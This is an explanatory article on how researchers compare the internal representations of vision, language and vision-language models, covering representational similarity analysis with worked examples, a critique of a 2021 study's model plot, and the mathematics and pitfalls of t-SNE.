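# Comparing the representations of vision, language and vision-language models: what t-SNE plots and similarity scores show and do not show

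## What does it mean to say that two neural networks represent things alike?

A neural network is a program that passes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. It is also called an embedding or a vector, and it can be treated as a point in space. Representational similarity, or representational alignment (unrelated here to human values), is how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Researchers score it for pairs of networks and often draw the scores as a map on which each point is a whole network. Some have read such maps as evidence that networks form families according to whether they learned from images, text or both. Others think all networks are converging on a single structure.

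### Four kinds of model

An *image classifier* learns to assign each photograph to one category from a fixed list. A standard example is ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. The chosen class is of little use for comparing networks. Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021) instead used the vector from the last stage before classification in *Does language help generalization in vision models?*. The paper's plot shows all but one of the kinds of model described here side by side.

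A *self-supervised vision model* learns from images without labels or captions, so its training task has to come from the images themselves. MAE (masked autoencoder) receives an image with many patches missing and learns to reconstruct them. DINOv2 learns largely by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same image. Devillers and colleagues did not include models of this kind.

A *language model* learns from text alone. GPT-2 predicts the next word or word fragment from the text before it, while BERT fills in words blanked out of a sentence.

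The fourth kind learns from images and text together, and the best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The step then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. A batch of 32,768 has more than a billion mismatched pairs. The two encoders learn to map their inputs into a shared vector space but remain separate networks, so CLIP can appear as two points on a plot of models. The term *vision-language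 model* also covers networks such as VirTex, which learns about images by generating captions for them.

### Why the numbers do not match up

ResNet-50 turns a photograph of a cat into a list of 2,048 numbers, while BERT-base turns the word "cat" into a list of 768, so the two can't be compared by subtracting one list from the other.

Even if two networks produced lists of activations of equal length, comparing them number by number would hardly help, because nothing in training fixes what each position in the list stands for. If the random starting weights favour no direction, training is exactly as likely to follow any given course with all activations rotated by some fixed amount as it is without the rotation (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*). The orientation of the finished space is therefore a matter of chance, as is the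 order of the units in a layer.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained one small network several times on the same images of handwritten digits, changing only random factors such as the starting weights. The network compressed each image to two numbers, so they could plot its vectors directly. The plots differed from run to run, but the distances between digits stayed approximately the same.

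Moschella and colleagues' second test used English word vectors from two older methods, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different data. For about 20,000 words that both contain, the average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01, which is what unrelated vectors would give. They then described each word by its cosines to 300 anchor words within its own space, and the average cosine between a word's two descriptions was 0.86. A word's closest match in the other space was usually the word itself, so the high average was not just a result of all the descriptions resembling one another. However, the lists of each word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.39, where 1 means identical lists.

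### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

Neuroscientists had faced this difficulty earlier. A brain scan measures small blocks of tissue, an electrode measures single cells and a computer model has artificial units, with no known correspondence between them. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the distances among each system's activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, traces the idea to mathematical psychology and notes that Laakso and Cottrell had correlated the dissimilarity structures of artificial networks in 2000.

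The procedure starts with a *probe set*, the list of items used to compare two systems. For each system, the researcher computes the distance between the vectors for every pair of items and enters the results in a square table, the *representational dissimilarity matrix* (RDM). If f(x) is the vector for item x, the entry in row i and column j is the distance between f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ). The table is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so n items give n(n − 1)/2 distinct entries. Because the rows and columns correspond to items, two RDMs for the same probe set have the same size and order even if the systems have different numbers of units. In *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the researcher correlates the two RDMs.

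With only four items, the distances can be calculated by hand. Suppose Model A represents each item with two numbers: cat (0, 0), dog (0, 3), car (4, 0) and truck (4, 3). Suppose Model B uses three: cat (0, 0, 0), dog (4, 0, 0), car (2, 3, 6) and truck (2, −3, 6). Pythagoras's theorem gives the distance between any two items. For example, the distance from cat to truck is √(4² + 3²) = 5 in Model A and √(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7 in Model B.

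| Model A | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| car | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| truck | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

| Model B | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| dog | 4 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| car | 7 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| truck | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

Reading the upper half of each table row by row gives 3, 4, 5, 5, 4, 3 for Model A and 4, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6 for Model B. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two such lists rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Subtracting each list's mean (4 and 6.33), multiplying the deviations pair by pair and adding the products gives 4. Dividing this by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(4 × 7.33) = 5.42, gives a correlation of 0.74.

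Rotating Model A by a quarter turn moves the dog from (0, 3) to (−3, 0) but doesn't change any distances, so the score stays at 0.74. Doubling all of Model A's coordinates doesn't change the score either. But if dog and car swap vectors in Model B, its RDM has the same six distances in different cells, and the correlation drops to exactly 0, because the score depends on which items are close to each other.

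The correlation of 0.74 comes from both models separating the animals from the vehicles, which is all they have in common. In Model A the cat is closer to the car than to the truck, while in Model B the two distances are equal. Two networks can have a fairly high correlation just because they share one coarse division, even if they agree on no finer distinctions.

### How images and text can share a probe set

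RSA can compare two systems that receive different kinds of input. The cat's row can come from a photograph in one model and from the word "cat" in the other, as long as someone has matched each photograph to its text.

One way to compare a vision model with a language model is to pair images with class names. Devillers and colleagues did this with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They represented each class by the average vector of its images in the vision model and by the vector of its name in the sentence "a photo of x." in the language model. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) also averaged on the text side, using a word's vectors from many Wikipedia sentences so that no single context would dominate. Because averaging over a class removes whatever distinguishes one cat photograph from another, these studies compare concepts and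 cannot detect whether two models agree about individual pictures.

The other way is to pair each image with its own caption. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) took images and captions from Wikipedia and built one table from the image vectors and one from the caption vectors. As in an RDM, entry (i, j) relates images i and j in one table and captions i and j in the other, but the entries are inner products, which measure closeness, instead of distances. Every picture keeps its own row, but a caption mentions only part of what its picture contains, and a vision model may well separate two images by a background that neither caption describes. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that views carrying different information may limit how far representations can converge. A low score between a vision model and a language model may thus reflect the captions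 as much as the models.

### Plots of models and plots of inputs

RDMs can be plotted in two ways, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) shows both for simulated brain responses to 92 images. In a *plot of inputs*, each point is an image, and points lie close together if the images evoked similar patterns. This plot shows the structure within a single representation; in the paper's example, animate and inanimate objects form separate clusters. In the second kind of plot, each point is an entire RDM, and points lie close together if the RDMs correlate. When the RDMs come from neural networks, this is a *plot of models*, and a cluster in it is a group of networks rather than a group of images.

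Three choices lie behind every plot of models. Researchers decide what to compare, meaning the layer that supplies the vectors and the probe set that goes in. They decide how to score the similarity of two models. And they decide which algorithm turns the table of scores into positions on a page. Studies differ on all three:

| Study | Representations and probe set | Similarity measure | Layout method |
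|---|---|---|---|
| Nili and colleagues | Simulated brain responses and candidate models, 92 images | Kendall rank correlation of RDMs | Multidimensional scaling |
| Devillers and colleagues | Vision, language and vision-language models, 1,000 ImageNet classes | Pearson correlation of RDMs | t-SNE |
| Huh and colleagues | 78 vision models, photographs of places | Share of nearest neighbours in common | UMAP |

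The choice of correlation coefficient alone can change a score considerably. Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances, because it is often unsafe to assume a linear relation between two sets of distances. On the cat-and-truck tables, Spearman's rank correlation gives 0.85 and the version of Kendall's that they prefer gives 0.53, against 0.74 for Pearson's. Plotting the models also adds some distortion, since a flat page can seldom reproduce all the distances among many models. Multidimensional scaling is designed to match the distances themselves, whereas t-SNE and UMAP focus on keeping near neighbours close together. In Nili and colleagues' plot of RDMs, the distances on the page had a correlation of 0.94 with those in the underlying table. They still warn that such plots are descriptive and that conclusions need statistical tests.

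A plot of models can include networks of any size because it doesn't require distances between one network's vectors and another's. A plot of inputs that mixes vectors from two networks does require them. If the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the distance is undefined. If they have the same number, the distance can be computed, but it mostly reflects how the two spaces happen to be oriented. Model A and its quarter-turned copy have identical geometry, yet their vectors for the dog, (0, 3) and (−3, 0), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Given such data, a layout algorithm may well draw a separate cluster for each network, but the gap between the clusters would not be evidence that the networks organise their inputs differently.

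Vectors from two models can look unrelated until one model's space is translated into the other's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared text models that all represent a text as 768 numbers. For the same text, vectors from the models GTR and Granite had an average cosine of −0.03, which rose to about 0.8 after a learned translation from one space to the other. Among three models built on BERT, the untranslated cosines were already between 0.38 and 0.68, presumably because the models had inherited part of their coordinate system from BERT. CLIP's image and text vectors also share a space, but because its training objective forces them into one.

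For other pairs, researchers must first map one space onto the other. Running principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest spread, separately on each model does not do this. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows, using repeated trainings of one network, that PCA fitted to each space separately gives similar-looking pictures, but PCA fitted to one space and applied to the others leaves them misaligned. Li and colleagues instead used Procrustes analysis, which takes known image-word pairs and finds the rotation or reflection that brings a vision model's vectors closest to their partners in a language model. Where the two spaces had different numbers of dimensions, they first used PCA to shrink the larger one. Their t-SNE plot of five words shows the vision vectors before and after mapping, alongside the language vectors.

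Points that meet on a plot like that are close partly because the map was fitted to bring them together. Pairs left out of the fitting give a fairer test. For their scores, Li and colleagues fitted the map on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the remaining 30%.

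## Where did the 2021 study place vision, language and vision-language models?

CLIP did well on image-recognition tasks it had not been specifically trained for, possibly because learning from captions had tied its visual features to meanings, an idea known as semantic grounding. Devillers and colleagues tested this idea in 2021. Most of their paper measures performance in clustering, learning from a few examples, transfer to new tasks and resistance to adversarial images. Training with text brought no advantage over standard supervised training on images in any of these, although Bielawski, Van De Cruys and colleagues later found that CLIP did better on human-centric subjects such as movie genres (*When does CLIP generalize better than unimodal models?*, 2022). The 2021 paper also compares the representations themselves and puts fifteen networks on one plot.

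### The fifteen networks

| Networks | Training data | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k, 1.3 million images | Classify images |
| BiT-M | ImageNet-21k, 14 million images | Classify images |
| SIN, SIN-IN, SIN-IN+FIN | Stylised ImageNet, alone or with the original images | Classify images |
| Three adversarially trained networks | ImageNet-1k with small, deliberately misleading changes | Classify images |
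| CLIP (image encoder) | 400 million image-text pairs | Match images with texts |
| TSM | About 100 million narrated video clips | Match video, sound and text |
| VirTex | MS-COCO, about 120,000 captioned images | Write captions |
| ICMLM | MS-COCO, about 120,000 captioned images | Fill in words hidden from captions |
| BERT, GPT-2, CLIP (text encoder) | Text; for CLIP's encoder, text paired with images | Predict words; for CLIP's encoder, match texts with images |

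The first eight networks are vision-only, the next four are vision-language models, and the last three take text as input. Stylised ImageNet is a version of ImageNet designed to push networks towards recognising shapes, because standard ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. SIN learned from stylised images only, and SIN-IN learned from both versions. SIN-IN+FIN is SIN-IN trained further on the ordinary images. The adversarially trained networks learned from images altered slightly in ways that make an ordinary classifier fail.

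All twelve networks that take images or video have a ResNet-50 backbone, meaning that their main stack of layers follows the same design. Differences between them are therefore less likely to come just from the number or kind of layers. The backbones are not identical, however. Radford and colleagues changed several parts of ResNet-50 for CLIP, including the final step, which averages the activations over all positions in the image. They replaced it with an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each position. BiT-M uses group normalisation and weight standardisation instead of batch normalisation, which most vision networks of the time used to rescale activations with statistics from a whole batch of images. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that batch normalisation was harmful when a network moved to new tasks.

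The training data varied far more than the architecture. CLIP learned from more than 3,000 times as many images as VirTex or ICMLM. BiT-M is a partial control for dataset size, since it is vision-only and learned from about eleven times as many images as the standard ResNet-50. But CLIP still had nearly thirty times as many as BiT-M. The training tasks also varied, even among the vision-language models. CLIP and TSM learned to match inputs of different kinds, while VirTex and ICMLM learned to produce words.

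### How the study measured distances between classes

With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the probe set, each network's RDM has 499,500 distinct distances. For the networks that take images, the distance between classes i and j was

d(i, j) = ‖ (μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ²/nᵢ + σⱼ²/nⱼ) ‖

Here μᵢ is the average of the network's vectors for the nᵢ images of class i, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of each unit (each position in the vector) across those images. The denominator is the standard error from Welch's t-test, which tests whether two groups have different means when their spreads may differ. Dividing μᵢ − μⱼ by this standard error, unit by unit, gives one t-value for each unit. The double bars stand for the norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared t-values.

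Suppose a network has two units and each class has 50 images. The averages of two classes differ by 1 on the first unit and by 4 on the second. Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.5 on the first unit and 5 on the second. The ordinary distance between the averages is √(1² + 4²) = 4.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second unit. The standard errors of the differences are √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1 and √(25/50 + 25/50) = 1, so the t-values are 10 and 4 and the normalised distance is √(10² + 4²) = 10.8. The first unit now contributes most because its difference is twice its standard deviation within a class, while the second unit's difference is smaller than its standard deviation.

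If every class has the same number of images n, the formula multiplies all distances by the same √n, which doesn't affect the correlation between two RDMs. The normalised distance also depends on the network's axes, which matters more. If the two units in the example vary independently within each class, rotating the whole space by 45 degrees leaves the ordinary distance at 4.1 but cuts the normalised one from 10.8 to 5.8, because each new axis mixes the steady unit with the variable one. Unlike the ordinary distance, the normalised distance can therefore give different RDMs for two networks that differ only by a rotation.

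### Language models received a different distance

A language model produces only one vector per class, from the sentence "a photo of x.", so there is no spread within the class from which to calculate a standard error to divide by. Devillers and colleagues therefore used the plain Euclidean distance between the two classes' sentence vectors, both for language models and for CLIP's text encoder.

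The language models therefore differ from the other twelve networks in their training data, in their input, which was names instead of pictures, and in the formula used to calculate their distances. Each of these differences could contribute to any gap between them and the image networks. The names can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them.

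The missing normalisation could matter a good deal for some language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured the Euclidean distances between the vectors of words from Wikipedia articles, first with all 768 dimensions and then without those that varied most. With three dimensions removed, the distances in the last layer of GPT-2 accounted for only 33% of the variation in the original distances, compared with 99% in the last layer of BERT. Plain distances in GPT-2 may therefore mostly reflect a few dimensions. Switching off the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity, another common measure, barely changed GPT-2's predictions. The test used words in running text, so the effect on a thousand near-identical short sentences could be smaller or larger.

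Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted each dimension's mean and divided by its standard deviation across the sample. This made the models' similarities agree better with human judgments of word similarity in almost all layers. Devillers and colleagues could have applied the same correction to their sentence vectors. They could also have put each class name into many different sentences, which would have given a spread within each class and let them use the Welch formula for all fifteen networks.

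Some of the same researchers did treat all fifteen networks alike in a study of brain activity, *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022). For each network, they represented each of 50 photographs as one vector, computed from either the picture or the words "a photo of" followed by its label. The distance between two vectors was always one minus their Pearson correlation. They then correlated each network's RDM with RDMs from brain scans of five people who had viewed the photographs. The hippocampus has cells that respond to a particular person or thing whether it appears as a picture or as a name. In this region, the vision-language models as a group matched the scans better than the vision-only or language models did.

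This gives only weak independent support for treating vision-language models as a group. No two individual networks differed significantly. Across all the measurement points in the hippocampus, different people's scans did not agree (average correlation −0.012), and a reliable signal appeared only in the 30 or so points with the strongest responses. Choksi and colleagues also compared the networks with brains, not with each other, so their results don't show how the 2021 plot would have looked with equal treatment. Equal treatment also doesn't remove the problem of dominant dimensions. Correlation between vectors behaves much like cosine similarity, and dominant dimensions affect cosine similarity in BERT too. With one dimension removed, the rest of BERT's last layer accounted for only 21% of the variation.

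### The correlation matrix, the tree and the plot

Devillers and colleagues correlated the two RDMs for each of the 105 pairs among the fifteen networks. They presented the resulting 15-by-15 table of correlations as a tree and as a t-SNE plot.

The tree, or dendrogram, comes from hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two closest networks or groups until a single tree connects them all. The height at which two branches meet is the distance between them. All eight vision-only networks lie within 0.2 of each other, which means correlations of roughly 0.8 or higher if the distance is one minus the correlation, as is usual. The vision-language models join at a greater distance, and the language models are furthest away.

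The vision-only networks agreed closely even though some of them differ in ways that affect behaviour. Training on stylised images shifts a classifier from texture towards shape, and adversarial training makes it resist changes that fool a standard ResNet-50. BiT-M learned from a much larger collection and has different normalisation layers. None of these differences changed the distances between class averages much. VirTex and ICMLM have the same backbone but were further from the group, even though their training sets were the smallest of all. Having more data than the classifiers therefore can't explain why vision-language models in general differ from them, though having too little data might explain the difference for these two.

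Devillers and colleagues read the t-SNE plot as showing the vision-language models apart from both the vision-only networks and the language models. They concluded that multimodal representations are neither visual nor linguistic, nor something in between. The last part is the most surprising, since one might expect a network that learns from images and text to fall somewhere between networks that learn from only one of them. It is also the hardest to establish from these pictures. A dendrogram, for example, cannot place a network between two groups, because the network has to join one of them or a branch that already connects both.

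A footnote restricts the conclusion to relative terms, so the claim is only that a vision-language model is less similar to the vision-only networks than they are to each other, not that it has nothing visual about it. CLIP's image encoder could share most of its class structure with ResNet-50 and still fall outside a group whose members correlate at 0.8 or more.

Using different formulas doesn't affect the distance between the vision-only and the vision-language networks, because both kinds processed images and the study applied the Welch formula to both. The outlying position of the language models is much less secure. It may come partly from the formula and partly from using names instead of pictures, and the study can't separate these from the effect of learning from text alone.

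### How the conclusion changed before publication

The first version of the paper, posted in April 2021, claimed that BiT-M's representations were just as "linguistic" as CLIP's. The September 2021 version, which appeared at the CoNLL conference that November, shifted the emphasis from comparing BiT-M with CLIP to comparing several vision-language models with several vision-only ones. In that version, BiT-M belonged to the compact vision-only group while CLIP lay outside it, and "linguistic" no longer described either model.

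The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, because BiT-M and CLIP could be equally similar to language models while differing from each other. But a reader of the first version could easily think that a large classifier and CLIP had learned much the same representation, which the published tree does not support.

### The vision-only group contained only classifiers

The study included no self-supervised models. All eight vision-only networks had learned to assign labels to images, and seven of them had learned the same 1,000 ImageNet classes from the original photographs, altered copies or both. The study also used those 1,000 classes as its probe set, so it compared the vision-only networks on distinctions that nearly all of them had been trained to make. VirTex, ICMLM and CLIP had instead learned from images with text.

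The distance formula may have strengthened this effect. Training a classifier tends to group its representations of images by class and separate the classes from each other, and the Welch formula measures how far apart two classes are relative to the spread within them. Networks trained this way might well produce more similar class distances than networks that were not trained to separate the ImageNet classes.

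The vision-only models may form a tight group because they learned without language, or because they learned ImageNet's categories. A ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs without labels would have helped distinguish these explanations. If it had been close to the classifiers, the more likely cause would have been the absence of language or the use of ImageNet photographs. If it had been as far from them as CLIP was, the labels would have been the better explanation, and "vision-only" would have been the wrong name for the group.

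## How does t-SNE place models, and can its clusters and gaps be trusted?

The gaps between kinds of network on the 2021 plot come partly from the networks and partly from t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), the algorithm that turned a table of correlations into positions on a page. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but constrains longer distances only loosely. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the method in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008) and tried it on data such as 6,000 images of handwritten digits. A plot of fifteen networks has far fewer points, so some of the standard advice about t-SNE doesn't apply to it.

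### From distances to neighbour weights

In an imaginary example, fifteen models form three families of five. The squared distance between two models is 0.1 if they belong to the same family and 0.9 if they don't.

For each model i, t-SNE spreads a total weight of 1 over the other fourteen. The weight on model j is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j, and the sum runs over every model k except i. The bandwidth σᵢ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. A small bandwidth puts nearly all the weight on the closest models, and a large one spreads it more evenly.

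The user chooses a single number, the *perplexity*, and the algorithm searches for the bandwidth σᵢ that gives each point's weights this perplexity. Perplexity is 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the weights. If a point's weight is split equally among five others, with none on the rest, the perplexity is exactly 5, so the setting works as a soft count of neighbours. For the fifteen imaginary models, 2σ² = 0.2 gives a perplexity of almost exactly 5. Each of the four other family members then has a weight of 0.239, and each of the ten outsiders has 0.004.

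t-SNE sets a separate bandwidth for each point, which evens out differences in density. In Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. A tight cluster on a plot of models therefore doesn't show that its members are especially similar.

The weights need not be mutual. An isolated model has to put its weight somewhere, even on models that have much closer neighbours of their own. The next step averages the two directions:

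pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Here n is the number of points. The pᵢⱼ add up to 1 over all ordered pairs, and each point's total is at least 1/(2n). Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this formula because, with a single bandwidth for all the data, an outlier would have almost no weight with any other point and could end up nearly anywhere in the plot.

### From weights to positions

The points on the page have weights too, but a different formula produces them. If yᵢ is the position of model i, then

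qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

This is a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has much heavier tails than the bell curve (Gaussian) in the first formula. The heavy tails address what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, which is that a flat page cannot fit all the moderately distant neighbours at the right distance. For example, eleven points can all be equally far apart in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. With a t-distribution, moderate distances can become much longer on the page, which leaves room for gaps.

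In the imaginary example, a family member has about 55 times the weight of an outsider. If the members of each family sit on one spot, the families must be 2 units apart on the page to reproduce that ratio with a Gaussian, but 7.3 units apart with the t-distribution, so t-SNE produces wide gaps by design.

t-SNE then looks for positions that make the q's match the p's. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

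C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

and reduces it by gradient descent, moving all the points a little at a time in the direction that lowers C. Two points attract each other if p is larger than q and repel each other if it is smaller.

The divergence rises much more when close neighbours are drawn far apart than when distant points are drawn close together. A close pair drawn far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.23. For a distant pair drawn close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the pair's own term is slightly negative (−0.023). This error still raises the total a little, because the q's must add up to 1 and an oversized q leaves less for other pairs.

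The descent usually starts from random positions near the centre of the page and can stop in a *local minimum*, a layout that no small movement improves even though a better layout exists. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that even a simple line of points can come out tangled, because parts of it interlock early on and later steps can't separate them. To make good layouts easier to reach, t-SNE begins with *early exaggeration*, which multiplies all the p's by a constant for the first part of the run. The clusters contract into tight clumps, which can move past each other through the empty space between them. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 version used 12 for the first 250.

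The size of the gaps in the final plot also depends on such settings. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) also applies exaggeration at the end of the run. In a plot of a million digits, a factor of 12 for the last 250 of 1,000 steps made the clusters shrink and become easier to tell apart, although the data were the same.

### What t-SNE fixes and what it leaves open

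The fifteen imaginary models have a perfect layout, in which each family sits on a single point and the three points form an equilateral triangle with sides of 7.3. Every q then equals its p, so the mismatch that t-SNE minimizes is zero.

Moving one model from its family to another raises the t-SNE loss to 0.53. Doubling one family's distance from the other two raises it to only 0.018, about a thirtieth of that, because pairs from different families carry 4% of the total weight. The layout is therefore fairly good evidence of which models are neighbours but poor evidence of how far apart the families are.

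Wattenberg and colleagues' Distill article includes a similar case with three clusters of 50 points, in which one pair of clusters was five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the plot showed this difference fairly well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the difference well.

Directions in a t-SNE plot have no meaning. The objective that t-SNE minimizes depends only on distances between points, so rotating or mirroring the plot doesn't change it, and left to right can't be read as a scale from vision to language. Whether a model appears between two distant groups depends on long distances, which the objective hardly constrains. A t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that vision-language models lie between vision models and language models.

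### Fifteen points leave few neighbours to preserve

The perplexity must be smaller than the number of points. The default in scikit-learn's *TSNE*, a widely used Python implementation, is 30, and the documentation recommends values between 5 and 50. With fifteen models, the default is too high and only the bottom of the recommended range is available. At a perplexity of 14, t-SNE would have to weight all fourteen other models equally for every model, so the plot would be the same whatever the data.

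Arora, Hu and Kothari, in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, suggest a perplexity of roughly the expected cluster size, but the groups in a plot of models often differ in size. If the groups contain eight, four and three networks, as the vision-only, vision-language and text-input networks did in 2021, each network in the smallest group has only two companions, which can supply a perplexity of at most 2. At a setting of 5, t-SNE has to widen the bandwidth for each of the three text-input networks until networks outside the group receive substantial weight. If a network's two companions are equally close and the other twelve networks are equally far away, those twelve receive about 22% of its weight, regardless of how far away they are.

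Low perplexities can produce false clusters. In the Distill article, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions appeared to form striking clusters at a perplexity of 2. It's unclear how far this carries over to fifteen points, since a perplexity of 5 already covers a third of them. But when the company Two Six Technologies tested settings on 691 data sets of 10 to 10,000 points, the most accurate plots mostly came from perplexities between 2 and 16.

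Unless the user specifies that the entries are distances, scikit-learn's t-SNE treats each row in a table of pairwise scores between models as a vector. Two networks then end up close together if they have similar scores with all the others, which is not quite the same as being similar to each other. Readers of a paper that mentions only "t-SNE on the similarity matrix" can't tell whether it treated the rows as vectors or the entries as distances.

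### When t-SNE is certain to find the clusters

t-SNE has a solid mathematical defence for data that really do contain well-separated clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger analysed the early-exaggeration phase and proved that the points of each such cluster contract at an exponential rate into a small ball. In this phase the algorithm behaves much like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points using the eigenvectors of a similarity table. Their test on 10,000 handwritten digits suggests that early exaggeration does nearly all the clustering and that the remaining steps mostly rearrange the result. Agreement between t-SNE and spectral clustering is therefore not independent confirmation, as they point out.

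Two clusters could each contract and still land on the same spot. In 2018 Arora and colleagues proved that this is unlikely if most distances within a cluster are close to a typical value and the squared distances between clusters are larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points. t-SNE then has at least a 99% probability of separating all the clusters, meaning that two points from one cluster are at most half as far apart on the page as either is from any point in another cluster. The clusters don't have to be completely distinct in the ordinary sense. For data from several round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, each with a radius of about d^(1/2), the centres only have to be about d^(1/4) apart.

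A plot of fifteen models is far outside the range of this theorem. The number of clusters must be much smaller than the fifth root of the number of points, so three clusters would require far more than 243 points. The exaggeration factor must also be well above k²√n log n and well below n, for k clusters and n points. With three clusters and fifteen points, it would have to be both well above 94 and well below 15, which is impossible. t-SNE may still find the clusters, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

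The guarantee is also only that clusters in the data produce clusters on the page, whereas readers of a plot need to infer clusters in the data from clusters on the page. Linderman and Steinerberger draw one conclusion of this kind, that with strong enough exaggeration, the number of separate clusters on the page equals the number in the data. But this holds for data already known to contain clusters, and they define clusters by the weights pᵢⱼ, not the distances. Very different distances can produce identical weights.

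### The same plot from clustered and almost unclustered data

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026), in *t-SNE exaggerates clusters, provably*, proved that how strongly the data cluster and how extreme the outliers are "cannot always be inferred from the t-SNE output". They measure the strength of a clustering mainly by the *silhouette score*. For each point, a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the data set's score is the average over all points. It is near 1 when clusters are tight and well separated, and near 0 when points are about as far from their own cluster as from the nearest other one.

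Bergam and colleagues showed that for any clustered data set, there is another with a silhouette arbitrarily close to zero and exactly the same possible t-SNE layouts at every perplexity. They call this second data set an impostor. The first preprint of the paper, by Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), gives an example of 100 points with a silhouette of 0.918 in the plot and 0.006 in the data.

The proof is that adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator of p(j|i) by exp(−c/2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. For example, adding 10 to the squared distances between the fifteen imaginary models turns 0.1 and 0.9 into 10.1 and 10.9. With 2σ² = 0.2, the term for a family member changes from exp(−0.5) to exp(−50.5), and the term for an outsider from exp(−4.5) to exp(−54.5). Both before and after the change, the family member's term is e⁴ ≈ 54.6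 times the outsider's.

| | Clearly separated models | Barely separated models |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within and between families | 0.1 and 0.9 | 10.1 and 10.9 |
| Distance within and between families | 0.32 and 0.95 | 3.18 and 3.30 |
| Silhouette in the data | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Weight on a family member and on an outsider | 0.239 and 0.004 | 0.239 and 0.004 |
| Silhouette in the best t-SNE layout | 1 | 1 |

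In one data set, models from different families are three times as far apart as models from the same family, while in the other they are only 4% further apart. The best t-SNE layout is the same for both data sets, with each family on a single point.

Multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't affect t-SNE either, because the bandwidths adjust to it. We can therefore rescale the distances and convert them to correlations between RDMs, where the distance is one minus the correlation. The clearly separated models correlate at 0.68 within a family and 0.05 between families. Dividing the distances of the barely separated models by 5 gives correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.34 between families. Most researchers would call the first set three families and the second set one, but t-SNE can't distinguish them.

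Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor from a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. The t-SNE plots of the real data and the impostor were almost indistinguishable, but the table of distances and the dendrogram showed much weaker clusters in the impostor.

The impostor preserves the order of all the distances, so each point keeps the same nearest neighbours. In these examples, t-SNE exaggerates the size of a real difference. A cluster of vision-language models on a plot could therefore appear because their RDMs correlate consistently, but only a tiny bit, more with each other than with those of other models. The plot alone wouldn't show how small that difference was.

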